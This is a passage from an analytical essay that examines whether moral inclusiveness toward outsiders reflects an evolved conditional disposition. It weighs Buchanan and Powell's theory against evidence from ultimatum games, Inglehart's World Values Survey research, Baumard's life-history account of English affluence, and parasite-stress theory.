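Buchanan and Powell's account relies only partly on a fixed psychology. In the conditional account described earlier, *a* = *f*(*c*), an innate rule turns conditions (*c*) into an attitude (*a*). Their version is closer to *a* = *f*(*c*, *k*), where *k* is the culture people have learned. When threat is high, *k* has little influence. They think it will be extremely hard for cosmopolitan ideals to overcome people's fear and disgust if another group is extremely hostile or seems to carry deadly diseases. When threat is low, the outcome depends mostly on *k*. The innate part therefore explains why inclusion fails under high threat,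 but explains little about which morality people will adopt when threat is low.

This suggests a test that Buchanan and Powell don't propose. If they are right, inclusiveness should vary more among safe societies than among threatened ones, because culture can make societies diverge only when they are safe. Comparing the average attitudes of safe and threatened societies would not reveal this difference in variation. If attitudes varied just as widely among threatened societies, the innate disposition would be constraining them less than Buchanan and Powell claim.

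Buchanan and Powell further reduce the role of evolution by saying that their reply to the evoconservatives requires only that people have the flexible capacity, not that it be an adaptation. They illustrate this with another possible history, in which the earliest humans lived in tiny family groups and cooperated with everyone they met, since anyone they met was probably a relative. When groups later grew and came into conflict, the cultures that taught people to distinguish "us" from "them" would have survived. In this history, exclusion is largely a cultural addition to an indiscriminate willingness to cooperate.

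Buchanan and Powell think the evidence favours a more groupish beginning. Chimpanzees, whose food is scarce and scattered, often raid and kill members of other groups, while bonobos have plentiful food and live in relative peace. Humans are equally related to both. But bonobos have smaller skulls and teeth and other juvenile features also found in domesticated animals, where they are apparently by-products of selection against aggression. Bonobos therefore probably became peaceful after they split from chimpanzees, and the ancestor both apes share with humans was probably more like a chimpanzee. Buchanan and Powell accept that this inference could be overturned, and they also cite evidence of warfare among prehistoric hunter-gatherers.

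Either history would refute the claim that human beings are incapable of inclusion, but they don't equally support the claim that rapid moral change expresses a fixed disposition. If human psychology was originally inclusive and culture restricted it, culture could also lift the restrictions without any evolved response to threat.

### Fair offers and market societies

Buchanan and Powell's use of the ultimatum game raises the same difficulty. They cite 2010 experiments by Joseph Henrich and his collaborators that compared societies with different degrees of "market integration". In the version they describe, the second player is a stranger who says beforehand which offers they would refuse. Buchanan and Powell report that people from societies with high market integration were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly, while people from communities without robust markets tended to have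 few qualms about very unequal splits.

They say this supports their thesis that people have an adaptively plastic trait. But their explanation is that norms of fairness spread through cultural selection in populations that had institutions for cooperating with strangers. They credit the underlying idea to the sociologist Norbert Elias and others. Once peaceful dealings with strangers are common and profitable, cultural selection favours people whose behaviour shows that they will cooperate on fair terms. On this explanation, the innate psychology is the same in every society, but that would also be true if people had learned the norms through a general ability to learn.

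If the fairer offers came from a switched disposition, such as the sharing rule suggested earlier for the Machiguenga, people wouldn't have to learn the local idea of a fair share. Researchers could test this explanation against cultural selection by studying a community soon after a market opened. If a disposition has been switched, offers should rise among people who have begun to trade, even if nobody has yet taught them the norms of established traders. If cultural selection is responsible, offers should rise more slowly, after contact with people who already hold those norms. Sauer, who disagrees with Buchanan and Powell about much else, also attributes the fairer offers to familiarity with norms for dealing with strangers.

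The experiments count against the idea that humans are hard-wired to treat strangers badly, which Buchanan and Powell most want to refute. But dividing money fairly falls short of inclusivist morality. Someone can respect a trading partner while denying moral standing to people outside the market, or to people sold in it, as in the Atlantic slave trade, which was a large market.

Buchanan and Powell also draw on the philosopher Victor Kumar, who argues that disgust evolved partly as a way of excluding people, since a disgusted face shows others whom to avoid. Culture influences which people someone finds disgusting, and Buchanan and Powell count this as further evidence of plasticity. It is also consistent with an innate disgust response whose targets are learned.

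### Is the tendency to exclude innate at all?

Clarke thinks that Buchanan and Powell, having given genes a smaller role in morality, should also have considered that morality may be entirely cultural in origin. Buchanan and Powell point out that ethnocentrism is automatic, appears across cultures and shows up in children from about age three, and that children tend to think each human group has a hidden essence. Clarke replies that three years gives children plenty of time to learn. Close relatives do most childcare, often in racially segregated societies, so children learn that people who look like them give them what they want. They also hear sermons, watch sport and notice how their carers treat others. Nor does appearing across cultures show that ethnocentrism is innate, since cooking does too and nobody thinks it is innate.

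Buchanan and Powell concede that the innateness of group bias "has not been established beyond a reasonable doubt", though they find the evidence strongly suggestive. Clarke sees this as bias deciding a question that the data leave open. She cites Kim Sterelny, who argues that adults organise children's learning environment so thoroughly that moral development can be reliable without genetic inheritance. Plasticity would then have a different basis, because children's morals would change whenever adults arranged that environment differently, and threat would matter mainly through its effect on the adults.

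Clarke says she isn't insisting that her alternatives are true, and they still have to account for experiments, cited by Buchanan and Powell, in which people favoured their own group even when the grouping was temporary and essentially meaningless. The participants couldn't have learned to favour that particular group, but they could have learned to favour their own team in general, so the experiments don't decide the matter either.

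Her complaint about the water flea is easier to settle from the book itself. A flea's armour is determined during a short period and then fixed for life. Buchanan and Powell often write as if people were similar, with cues that matter "during development". Elsewhere they say groups could toggle within a generation as well as between generations, and their theory of regression requires change within a generation. In their account of the Second World War, for example, the democracies took up dehumanising propaganda and bombed civilians once their enemies had made the world more dangerous. Adults made and accepted those decisions. If early experience had fixed their morals, the change should have taken decades.

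Buchanan and Powell say that the developmental pathway is unknown and that their theory needs only some pathway that works fairly reliably. That is enough to support the claim that exclusion isn't inevitable. But facultative and developmental plasticity predict different histories, so a version of the theory that allows both will fit most histories.

Clarke also objects to an evolutionary story in which men hunt and fight and women hardly appear. She suggests that morality may have begun with Pleistocene mothers, who bore helpless infants every two or three years and came to share the work with siblings, grandmothers and others. Caring for several children demands impulse control, attention to different needs, and judgment about whom to trust with a baby. She admits that this might change the larger theory only a little, since care for children could also depend on conditions such as feeling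 safe and well supported. Her version would give more weight to the quality of care children receive.

In *Reply to Comments*, Buchanan and Powell (2019) acknowledge complaints that the standard evolutionary story neglects women and oversimplifies the ancestral environment. They call some of the criticisms "well taken" but maintain that none undermines the book's core thesis.

### Did ancestral life reward both responses?

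In Buchanan and Powell's theory, the ancestral environment, or EEA, must have been harsh, so that its disappearance can explain why inclusion spread so late, and varied enough for natural selection to favour a flexible response over a fixed one. Lewens (2019), in *The Progress of Moral Evolution*, also finds tensions in how they use the concept. Buchanan and Powell write that the EEA was probably unfriendly to inclusion in most cases but had clear local exceptions, and they point to long-distance trade, marriage between groups and military alliances.

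Whether exceptions are enough depends on how common and valuable they were. In the earlier example of trusting strangers, if nine in ten places were dangerous, switching beat constant exclusion only for a person who judged places correctly more than 93% of the time. For someone who was right 75% of the time, switching would be better only if safe places yielded more than four times as much per meeting, with the losses in dangerous places unchanged. Alliances that saved a group from destruction might well have been worth that much, but the existence of trade and alliances isn't enough to show it.

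In *Précis*, a summary of his later book *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan (2020) argues more clearly that there was no single EEA, because the strength of selection for tribalism differed between places and periods. People with flexible minds could benefit from peaceful neighbours where they had them. This removes much of the tension, but leaves open how often peace was beneficial.

In the later book, Buchanan also argues that humans became so good at reshaping their surroundings that they achieved "surplus reproductive success", which freed them to take on moral commitments that did nothing for their reproduction. This moves the theory further from the flea example. Mass literacy, greater material well-being and a culture in which people give reasons for their views allowed some societies to use that freedom. He credits these conditions with what he calls the Two Great Expansions of the last three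 hundred years or so, in which people recognised the equal basic status of all persons and the moral standing of at least some animals.

Natural selection favoured the flea's unarmoured state for safe water, but it can't have favoured concern for battery hens as a way of winning useful allies. On Buchanan's revised view, ancestral selection explains why people can relax their hostility in peacetime, and the release from selection explains why some of them went on to care about creatures that can't repay them. Only the ability to relax hostility is a conditional disposition that would produce different attitudes in different conditions. In *How the Moral Community Evolves*, Powell, Mikhalevich and Buchanan (2021) argue that biases that once served human groups well now obstruct moral progress and have influenced philosophical and scientific research on animal minds.

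### Reasoning, inheritance and institutions

Brownstein and Kelly call the book's theory arguably the most persuasive naturalistic account of moral progress so far, but they criticize its dismissal of cultural evolution. Theories of cultural evolution hold that ideas, norms and skills change as people pass them on, and that some survive better than others. Buchanan and Powell object that such theories neglect reflection on norms. Brownstein and Kelly reply that abolitionism appears to have succeeded suddenly only because its preconditions, including norms and informal institutions that had survived and spread, took thousands of generations to accumulate. Theorists of cultural evolution also include deliberate reasoning in their accounts, as "guided variation", in which people produce new ideas on purpose and social processes then filter them.

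Buchanan and Powell's treatment of the ultimatum game supports this reply, since it relies on the cultural selection of norms. If cultural selection can explain fairness to strangers, it is hard to see why it would explain little about human rights. Brownstein and Kelly also find it odd not to call the spread of inclusive values moral progress when it happens without explicit reasoning. Whether or not a change like the one in Gallup's figures is called moral progress, a theory that explains it has to account for everyone who changed their mind, including those who never thought it through.

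Buchanan and Powell's emphasis on reasoning creates another problem, because they also suggest that threatened people tend to become closed-minded and dogmatic, and that effective moral reasoning may require favourable conditions. *Our Moral Fate* again gives reasoning a central role, and *Debating Buchanan's Our Moral Fate* (2021) argues that exercising moral reasoning can't be a luxury good. If it were, people in harsh conditions would have had little ability to reason their way towards the institutions that made life less harsh. Those institutions would have had to arise in some other way, such as through self-interest, accident or gradual cultural selection.

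Sauer uses the luxury-good hypothesis to argue against Buchanan and Powell. Inclusion is most urgent in places with poverty and violent conflict, where the hypothesis predicts that people won't be capable of it. For practical purposes, he argues, this proves the evoconservatives right "where it matters most". He recommends institutions that produce cooperation regardless of how people feel about outsiders. Buyers and sellers on opposite sides of the world benefit each other without any affection, and elections force ambitious politicians to take some account of other people's interests.

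This objection is more about the theory's implications than its truth, and Buchanan and Powell have a partial answer. They also want better public health, physical security and institutions that link groups, all of which reduce the threats that trigger exclusion. For example, a government that builds sewers to protect its own voters can also, without intending to, make the next generation less afraid of foreigners.

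Sauer also argues that exclusion comes more from revulsion and aggression than from a lack of empathy, and that people can quickly lose their disgust at a practice, whether conditions are good or bad. He claims that growing concern for outsiders did little to end discrimination against gay people, Jews and interracial couples. He offers little evidence for this, and relying on disgust is risky, since Nazi propagandists used it effectively by comparing Jews to plague-carrying rats.

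But if he is right about interracial marriage, many of the Americans in Gallup's polls may have stopped finding it repugnant without becoming more inclusive in general. Researchers could check this by looking at the same people's attitudes to other outsiders. Buchanan and Powell's dial predicts that falling threat would have improved those attitudes too, whereas losing one particular disgust could have left them unchanged.

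## Do people who grow up secure or rich develop more tolerant morals?

Surveys can test one prediction of Buchanan and Powell's theory, that people who grow up safe and well fed will be more tolerant of outsiders than people who grow up hungry or afraid. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart spent five decades collecting this kind of evidence, starting with six western European countries in 1970. He later founded the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in more than 100 countries since 1981. Security and tolerance usually go together in these surveys, but it is harder to show that one causes the other.

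### Scarcity and upbringing

Inglehart's theory in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values* (2007) rests on two hypotheses. One is the scarcity hypothesis, that people value most whatever they most urgently lack. He compares this to diminishing marginal utility, the economic principle that each extra unit of a good is worth less to its owner than the last. People short of food and safety put those first, while people with plenty of both care more about autonomy, self-expression and quality of life.

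The socialization hypothesis is that basic values form before adulthood and change little afterwards. If so, they are a case of developmental plasticity, and changes in a society's values should lag behind its prosperity. Ten or fifteen years after prosperity begins, the first people to grow up in it start to vote, and the society then changes through cohort replacement, as they take the place of their elders. Inglehart accepts that parents pass on their values, but thinks the inherited values gradually weaken if they conflict with what the children experience.

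The condition that matters is existential security, the feeling that survival can be taken for granted, which Inglehart stresses depends on welfare provision and equality as well as income. He would not expect many Kuwaitis to hold postmaterialist values, despite the country's wealth, because inequality and ineffective government left many people feeling insecure as they grew up. This may well be true, but the same reasoning lets a defender of the theory call any rich, intolerant country insecure after seeing its survey results. A fair test needs to measure security independently of the values it is supposed to explain.

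### What the surveys measured

In 1970 interviewers asked people to rank goals for their country, because almost everyone likes all of them. Some goals were materialist, such as economic growth, stable prices, order and fighting crime. Others were postmaterialist, such as free speech and more say in government and at work. Among people aged 65 and over, those with materialist priorities outnumbered those with postmaterialist ones by more than 12 to 1, but postmaterialists were the larger group among those aged 18 to 25.

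To see whether the young would come to resemble their grandparents as they aged, Inglehart and Christian Welzel followed the same birth cohorts through surveys held almost every year until 2000. No cohort was more materialist at the end than at the start, and most were slightly less so. As the older cohorts died, the countries became less materialist. In the early 1970s the United States had about three times as many materialists as postmaterialists, but by about 2000 it had 2.5 times as many postmaterialists as materialists.

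All the cohorts also became more materialist when inflation was high and less so afterwards. This looks like a facultative response on top of the developmental one, but it may be partly an artefact of the survey. Fighting rising prices is one of the goals on the list, so people may choose it in inflationary years because prices are the current problem. In survey experiments in the 1990s, the political scientist Harold Clarke and colleagues showed that replacing this goal with one about jobs changed how many people counted as materialists. Some of the rise in postmaterialism after 1980 may therefore reflect falling inflation. The survey's wording cannot so easily explain why younger cohorts were more postmaterialist than older ones in every year.

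Someone can rank free speech above prices without accepting foreigners. For a broader measure, Inglehart and Welzel took each country's average answers to scores of questions and used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to occur together. One of the two main dimensions they found runs from survival values to self-expression values. The table gives some of the answers at the survival end and shows how strongly each one correlates with the whole dimension, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

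| Answer typical of survival values | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Materialist goals come before postmaterialist ones | 0.87 |
| Men make better political leaders than women | 0.86 |
| Not highly satisfied with life | 0.84 |
| Rejects foreigners, homosexuals and people with AIDS as neighbours | 0.81 |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable | 0.78 |
| Does not rate own health as very good | 0.73 |
| Tolerance is not among the most important things to teach a child | 0.62 |
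| You have to be very careful about trusting people | 0.56 |

This pattern clearly includes intolerance, but it also includes poor health and dissatisfaction, which poverty can cause without changing anyone's morals. A correlation between national income and the whole index therefore exaggerates how closely income goes with tolerance. The correlations are also between national averages and may not hold among individuals within a country. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found that the correlations among items that Inglehart's theory requires appear mainly in a small group of rich democracies, so comparing a Swede's score with a Nigerian's is risky.

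*Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties* (Inglehart and Norris, 2017) reports more direct evidence on tolerance from five rich countries. There, 70% of pure materialists thought that employers should favour their own nationality over immigrants when jobs are scarce, compared with 25% of pure postmaterialists. Materialists were also six times as likely to reject foreigners as neighbours. These figures relate one attitude to another, so they show that people who worry less about survival are more tolerant, but not whether a secure childhood made them so.

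Inglehart's best evidence for that further step comes from comparing generations. In rich countries the young value self-expression much more than the old do, but in poor countries that have seen little growth for fifty years the generations hardly differ. If people became more conservative with age, the gap would appear everywhere. He adds that if a worldwide process such as the internet had spread the new values, poor countries would have changed too.

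The second inference is shakier, because growth also brings schools, universities and television, which spread ideas. "The Backlash Against the Silent Revolution", a chapter in Norris and Inglehart's *Cultural Backlash*, reports that about a third of Europeans born before 1945 had only a lower secondary education, compared with about 6% of those born between 1965 and 1996. Graduates are among the strongest supporters of socially liberal values. The chapter attributes this partly to their having grown up in relatively well-off families, but universities also teach such values and bring together people who hold them. Inglehart himself uses education as an indicator of security, which makes it hard to separate the conditional account from the rival transmission account statistically.

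The newest survey wave, which ended in 2022, gives mixed support to Inglehart's theory. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers of about 406,000 people in 76 countries since 1981. Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout, as Inglehart would expect. But values about tolerance and self-expression diverged, above all between rich Western countries and the rest, even though many non-Western countries became much richer. Neighbouring countries became more alike. Growing up with more money seems to have had different effects in different regions, so income is at most part of the explanation.

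### The authoritarian reflex

Inglehart also argues that when people feel insecure, they unite behind a strong leader, demand conformity and reject outsiders, a response he calls the authoritarian reflex. Inglehart and Norris trace it to the near-starvation in which people lived for most of human history. If a territory produces just enough food for one tribe and another moves in, perhaps only one will survive, so hostility to the newcomers is realistic. People will submit to a leader and give up their own goals in return for protection from an invasion, but they have little reason to do so in peacetime.

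Inglehart and Norris use the reflex to explain the growth of populist parties hostile to immigration. They separate two questions. The first is why some people vote for these parties and others don't. They attribute this to a backlash against cultural change among older, less educated and more religious voters, and find that economic circumstances matter surprisingly little. In data from 32 European countries, all five cultural variables predicted support for these parties, but only one of five economic variables did. Owners of small businesses supported them more strongly than low-paid manual workers did.

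The second question is why these parties are so much stronger than thirty years earlier. Inglehart and Norris attribute this to declining security, as real incomes and job security fell for much of the population, the gains from growth went to the top, and immigration rose. The two answers are compatible, because culture could determine who votes for a populist party at any given time while insecurity raises the vote overall. Similarly, differences in height within a school class are mostly genetic, but classes today are taller than those of a century ago because children eat better.

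The historical cases are less tidy than Inglehart and Norris suggest:

- The Nazis' share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 44% in 1933. Hitler was already chancellor at the 1933 election, and his followers intimidated opponents, but the party had won 37% in a freer vote in July 1932, so the rise during the Depression was real. However, the Depression also hit the United States very hard, and Americans elected Franklin Roosevelt.
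- The Danish People's Party rose from 7% in 2004 to 27% in 2014, with the recession of 2007–2009 in between. Those are results from elections to the European Parliament. In elections to Denmark's own parliament, the party won about 14% in 2007 and about 12% in 2011, after the recession, before jumping to 21% in 2015.

The Danish figures fit better with an effect of immigration, which became Europe's dominant political issue in 2015, than with an immediate reaction to economic loss.

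Later evidence also weakens the account of who votes for these parties. In *Cultural Backlash? How (Not) to Explain the Rise of Authoritarian Populism*, the political scientist Armin Schäfer reanalysed the European data, found only modest gaps in attitude between the generations, and argued that voting did not follow the pattern the theory requires. In Germany's federal election of February 2025, exit polls gave the anti-immigration AfD about 21% among voters under 25 and about 10% among those over 70. A defender of Inglehart could answer that young Germans grew up amid financial crisis, a pandemic and rising rents, and so feel less secure than their grandparents did. If so, surveys should show that the young Germans who vote for the AfD are those who felt least secure as children. Without that evidence, the theory can be made to fit any result by assuming that tolerant young people felt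 secure and intolerant ones did not.

In *Cultural Evolution* (2018), Inglehart says that today's insecurity does not come from real scarcity, because rich societies have abundant resources. He blames inequality, which outsourcing and automation have increased and which he expects artificial intelligence to increase further. But the story of the two tribes explains only why people would respond to hunger, and a rise in a chief executive's pay does not make anyone go hungry. An evolved response to falling behind others is conceivable, since relative status affected people's access to food and mates, but it would be a different mechanism and would need its own evidence.

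### Did tolerance come before wealth?

If security causes tolerance, security should change first. Damian Ruck, Alexander Bentley and Daniel Lawson (2018) tested whether it did in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*. Nobody asked about these values in the 1920s, so they estimated them from the later survey answers of people who grew up then. A woman born in 1915 who was surveyed in 1990, for example, represented people who grew up in the 1920s. Doing the same for later generations gave them estimates of each country's values across the twentieth century, which they compared with its income in each decade.

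In general, religion lost importance before incomes grew. Tolerance of homosexuality, divorce, abortion and other matters of individual rights predicted later growth even better than secularization did. Both results held after controlling for education and for cultural heritage that countries share.

This is a problem for Inglehart, especially because the method relies on his own assumption that people form their values early and then keep them. If people change their minds in adulthood, the answers of the woman born in 1915 reflect the values of 1990 as well as those of her youth, and the estimates for early decades become too modern. Members of her generation who lived long enough to be surveyed may also differ from those who died young. These errors would make the timing less certain, but they would not obviously reverse the order of events.

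A defender of the conditional account could also point out that income is a late and imperfect sign of security. Vaccination, clean water and an end to war can make childhood safer years before national income rises. If so, child mortality should have fallen before tolerance rose, and tolerance should have risen before the economy grew. If tolerance rose before either change, something other than security must have started it, and new ideas would be the obvious candidate. Growth could still have reinforced tolerance later, as in Buchanan and Powell's second feedback loop, but it would no longer explain its origin.

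Inglehart also claims that values came before democracy. In *Cultural Evolution* he argues that self-expression values had already spread in many authoritarian countries before 1990, so once the threat of Soviet intervention disappeared, the countries where these values were most widespread democratized quickly. A second study by Ruck and colleagues, *The cultural foundations of modern democracies* (2020), found the same order. Openness to diversity predicted a later move to democracy, but democracy did not predict much change in values. However, *Democracy by Demand?* (2017), by Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen, found that self-expression values did not make countries more likely to become democratic, after correcting for surveys having long covered democracies more fully than dictatorships. The values might still help existing democracies survive.

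The dispute over whether tolerant values or democracy came first matters here because democracies teach tolerance through schools, courts and campaigns. If democracy came first, that teaching could explain the values. If the values came first, it could not, but people could still have learned them from families, books or foreign broadcasts. Showing that the values came first would therefore rule out only one rival to the conditional account.

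### Baumard on English affluence

Innovation accelerated sharply in eighteenth-century England, and economic historians disagree about why. *Psychological origins of the Industrial Revolution* (Baumard, 2018) argues that evolved psychology explains part of the increase. England had become richer than any earlier society, and in this account affluence evoked different preferences from the same human brain. People became more patient, optimistic and trusting, and less materialistic, which made them more likely to innovate.

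Baumard's reasoning comes from life-history theory, the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms divide limited time and energy among growth, survival and reproduction. Investing in the future is worthwhile only for an organism that is likely to be there to benefit. Suppose that a person can have a reward *R* after *t* years and has a chance *m* of dying in each year. The reward's expected value is

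*R* × (1 − *m*)^*t*

With a 1% yearly risk of death, a reward of 100 due in ten years is worth about 90 now. With a 5% risk it is worth about 60, so taking 70 immediately is the better choice only at the higher risk. Wealth matters separately from mortality, because people can wait for a later harvest only if they have enough food stored to last until then.

The same logic applies to trust. If savings reduce the loss from trusting a hostile stranger in the earlier example from 10 to 3, trust is worthwhile when fewer than 25% of strangers are hostile, rather than fewer than about 9%. People could therefore become more trusting as they grew richer even if strangers were as dangerous as before.

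Baumard's evidence combines studies of how poverty affects people now with historical estimates of English living standards. His historical sources include Manuel Eisner's work on homicide in England. Homicide fell steeply there between the late Middle Ages and the eighteenth century, and Eisner connects the decline with growing self-control. Baumard's hypothesis is mainly about innovation, and only trust, among his four traits, comes close to morality. But if his mechanism is real, it is the best available candidate for the conditional generator, the innate mechanism that would turn conditions into moral attitudes.

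### Objections from history and economics

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Baumard's paper with more than twenty replies. The Netherlands is an obvious historical difficulty for his argument. On most estimates, income per head in Holland exceeded England's through the seventeenth and most of the eighteenth century, yet the Industrial Revolution began in England. This suggests that affluence alone is not enough to cause industrial innovation. It is weaker evidence against the claim that affluence makes morals more tolerant, since the Dutch Republic was famous for religious toleration and attracted refugees from all over Europe. But the Dutch were also active slave traders, and their toleration came partly from a revolt against Spanish religious persecution that began in the 1560s, before their richest period. England, too, had an older culture of economic liberty and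 individualism, which may have contributed to both its wealth and its inventiveness.

The measure of affluence is uncertain. Stephenson (2019), in *Timing is everything*, objects that Baumard relies on "increasingly fragile data indicators" for wealth. Much of the evidence for high English living standards comes from records of builders' pay in London. Stephenson has argued elsewhere that those records show what contractors charged customers, and that the workers received considerably less.

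Haushofer (2019), in *Psychological origins of the industrial revolution*, objects that claims of this sort need causal evidence and good measures of psychology, and he thinks Baumard has neither. England became rich only once, and many other things changed there at the same time. Nobody measured how patient or trusting people were in 1750, so historians have to infer it from behaviour, which can change without any change in psychology. A lottery winner may start saving because he finally has money left at the end of the month. Economists would say that his budget constraint had changed but his preferences had not. If the same thing happened in England, economics can explain the change in behaviour without an evolved psychological response to wealth.

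In another commentary, *The other angle of Maslow's pyramid*, Boudesseul and Rubiños (2019) dispute the link between affluence and innovation. They point to many innovations that came from scarce environments, where people have almost nothing to lose by trying something new. Allard and Marie, in their commentary, find the approach promising but want to add demographic, economic and sociological causes.

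Life-history theory can also predict the opposite of what Baumard claims. An older version distinguishes *r*-selection, which favours fast breeding where resources are plentiful and the population is sparse, from *K*-selection, which favours slower, more competitive organisms where a crowded population is short of resources. On this version, abundance goes with living fast, and flexible, innovative behaviour brings the greatest benefits in poor conditions, where the old way of life is failing. Theory can predict either result once the costs of innovation are counted as well as the benefits, so evidence about England can't support Baumard's version until those costs and benefits are measured.

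Replying to his critics, Baumard (2019) agrees with many of them that more work is needed. He asks for better data on living standards, preferences and innovation, and for models that include resources as well as mortality. He also wants statistical tests that separate three explanations of English inventiveness: genetic selection, rational choice and phenotypic plasticity, by which he means the evolved response to affluence. Genetic selection is the economic historian Gregory Clark's suggestion that thrifty, prosperous families had more surviving children for centuries. Rational choice is the more serious rival to plasticity as an explanation of moral change, because it explains the same changes with no evolved mechanism specific to them.

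### Plays, portraits and poor childhoods

Since then, Baumard and his collaborators have looked for traces of past psychology in old texts and pictures. Mauricio Martins and Baumard (2020), in *The rise of prosociality in fiction preceded democratic revolutions in Early Modern Europe*, counted words in English and French plays. Over time, words about cooperation became more common relative to words about dominance. The rise sped up before the English Civil War of 1642 and before the French Revolution of 1789, and higher income per head generally led to more cooperative vocabulary. The conditional account requires this order. But the vocabulary of plays depends on what playwrights chose to write and what audiences paid to see, and London audiences changed a good deal between 1580 and 1780. Playwrights could also copy the tone of earlier comedies they admired, which would be simple cultural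 transmission.

In another test, Lou Safra, Baumard and colleagues (2020) wrote a program that estimates how trustworthy today's viewers would find a painted face, based on features such as the set of the mouth, and ran it on several centuries of European portraits. Faces came to look more trustworthy, and the change followed rising income more closely than political institutions. Many readers objected strongly to the paper, and some compared it to phrenology. How trustworthy a face looks is poor evidence of how honest the sitter was or how much people trusted one another. A fashion for gentler expressions spreading among painters would give the same result.

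The most careful of these studies, *The cultural evolution of love in literary history* (Baumard and colleagues, 2022), covers fiction from 19 regions over 3,800 years. It found that romantic love featured more in richer periods, including in ancient Greece, Rome and India. To better test whether wealth was the cause, it used the spread of the heavy plough in medieval Europe. The plough raised yields mainly on heavy clay soils, so regions with such soils became richer for a reason unrelated to their literature. Love became more prominent there too. This answers part of Haushofer's complaint about causal methods, but only for romance, which has little to do with the treatment of outsiders. A richer region can also support more poets and travelling performers, which could also explain the result.

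Studies of living people test the theory more directly. In the 1990s, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina and began paying every member a share of the profits. In *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?*, Randall Akee and colleagues (2018) compared children in families that received the money with neighbours who did not. The unearned income made children more conscientious and agreeable. Relations within the families also improved, so the children may have responded to calmer parents rather than directly to the money. Neither explanation requires anyone to teach the children new values, so this is some of the better evidence for an evoked effect on personality. It doesn't show that the children became more accepting of outsiders.

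Laboratory results have been less dependable. Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues reported in 2011 that reading about rising mortality made people from poor backgrounds more impatient and people from rich backgrounds more patient. Gillian Pepper and colleagues (2017) tried to repeat this with British participants but did not find the same effect.

Researchers also dispute whether psychologists are using life-history theory correctly. In biology the theory consists mostly of mathematical models of traits such as age at maturity and number of offspring. Psychologists took from it the idea that people fall on a single scale from fast to slow, and that a hard childhood pushes them toward the fast end, making them mature early, take risks, act impulsively and trust little. Daniel Nettle and Willem Frankenhuis (2020), in *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology*, argue that the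 two fields now form largely separate research programmes under one name. They say that biologists' models do not generally imply the psychologists' central prediction. The models mostly describe how populations evolve under different conditions, and a pattern found across species need not appear in how one person responds to their upbringing.

The argument about discounting holds despite this criticism, since it follows arithmetically from the chance of living to collect a reward. The criticism applies to the larger claim that childhood conditions turn patience, trust and tolerance on or off together. If these traits don't change together, evidence that wealth makes people patient is no evidence that it makes them tolerant.

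### Foragers, farmers and the return of old attitudes

The historian Ian Morris connects wealth with morals over a much longer period. He argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way a society captures energy determines which values succeed in it. Foragers share food and resist anyone who tries to dominate them, because small mobile bands can't accumulate much, and they tolerate a fair amount of violence. Farming societies, which captured up to about 30,000 kilocalories per person per day, needed large organized workforces, and those that accepted kings, landlords and husbands' authority outcompeted those that didn't. Fossil fuels raised the figure to about 230,000 in the United States by 2000. Industrial economies work best with mobile, educated workers and customers, and they favour political and sexual equality and a strong dislike of violence.

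Morris thinks that evolution gave all people some core concerns, such as fairness, avoiding harm and loyalty, and that each kind of society interprets them in its own way. He attributes the variation to competition between societies and to people working out what benefits them, so his theory doesn't require an innate switch. It is also coarse. It can explain why industrial countries generally reject slavery, but not why countries with similar energy use, such as Saudi Arabia and the United States, differ greatly over women's rights.

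The economist Robin Hanson proposed his version mostly in essays on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. In his view, people's natural attitudes are those of foragers, and farming societies had to train them to behave differently. Religion, shame and fear of punishment made people obey superiors, stay married, work long hours and fight for their rulers. These pressures worked because disobedience could mean hunger or exile. As people grow rich, they fear these threats less, drop farmer norms and drift back towards equality, leisure, travel, sexual freedom and weaker religion. He makes an exception for work, where modern people submit to more supervision than most farmers would have accepted.

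Hanson's account resembles the alternative history that Buchanan and Powell considered, in which exclusion is largely a cultural addition to a more cooperative nature. Hanson's account fits the decline of religion and deference better than the growth of concern for strangers. Foragers share generously within the band, but no forager custom resembles a modern voter's support for asylum for people she will never meet. If Morris is right about foragers and violence, the modern dislike of violence isn't a return to forager values either.

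Of the four accounts, Baumard's depends most on an innate conditional disposition. If the English simply calculated that patience and trust now benefited them more, his evolutionary explanation is unnecessary. Hanson's account needs innate forager attitudes, but these are fixed. How strongly learned norms bind people varies with conditions, and ordinary fear of punishment could account for that. Inglehart's account would lose little without an innate conditional disposition, even though he speaks of a reflex. Diminishing marginal utility applies to any sensible person with limited means, and his socialization hypothesis requires only that people learn most when young.

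Rational adjustment and a disposition set early in life lead to different predictions about people whose circumstances have changed. Iris Kesternich and colleagues studied Germans who had gone hungry as children after the Second World War and found that they trusted others less as adults, decades into German prosperity. If people based their trust only on present conditions, those who had gone hungry would have had little reason to remain warier than those who had not. An innate mechanism that sets trust in childhood would explain the difference, but so would a lesson learned during the hunger that people rarely tested again because it had made them wary.

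## Do disease, war and economic loss narrow moral concern?

Germans who went hungry as children trusted other people less decades later, but someone can be wary of strangers without thinking strangers have fewer rights. Danger can draw people closer to their family and neighbours, make them stricter about custom, or turn them against outsiders. The conditional account depends on the last effect, since that is what narrows moral concern, but studies of disease and war often measure closeness or strictness.

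### How disease could make people avoid strangers

The biologists Randy Thornhill and Corey Fincher think infectious disease explains much of the variation in human values. They call any infectious organism a parasite, including bacteria and viruses, and their proposal is known as the parasite-stress theory. Fincher and Thornhill (2012), in *Parasite-stress promotes in-group assortative sociality*, argue roughly as follows:

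- Immune defences adapt to local strains. One study found at least 124 distinct, highly localised strains of a single human parasite in Peru and Bolivia.
- Strangers may therefore carry infections that local people can't fight off. They may also break local customs, such as ways of preparing food, that keep infection down.
- People who fall ill depend on those around them. Among the Shiwiar of the Amazon, who lacked ready access to modern medicine, food and care from the group greatly reduced deaths.
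- Where infection is common, people do best to stay near home, favour their own group and avoid outsiders. Where it is rare, trade, marriage and new ideas from outside are worth the risk.

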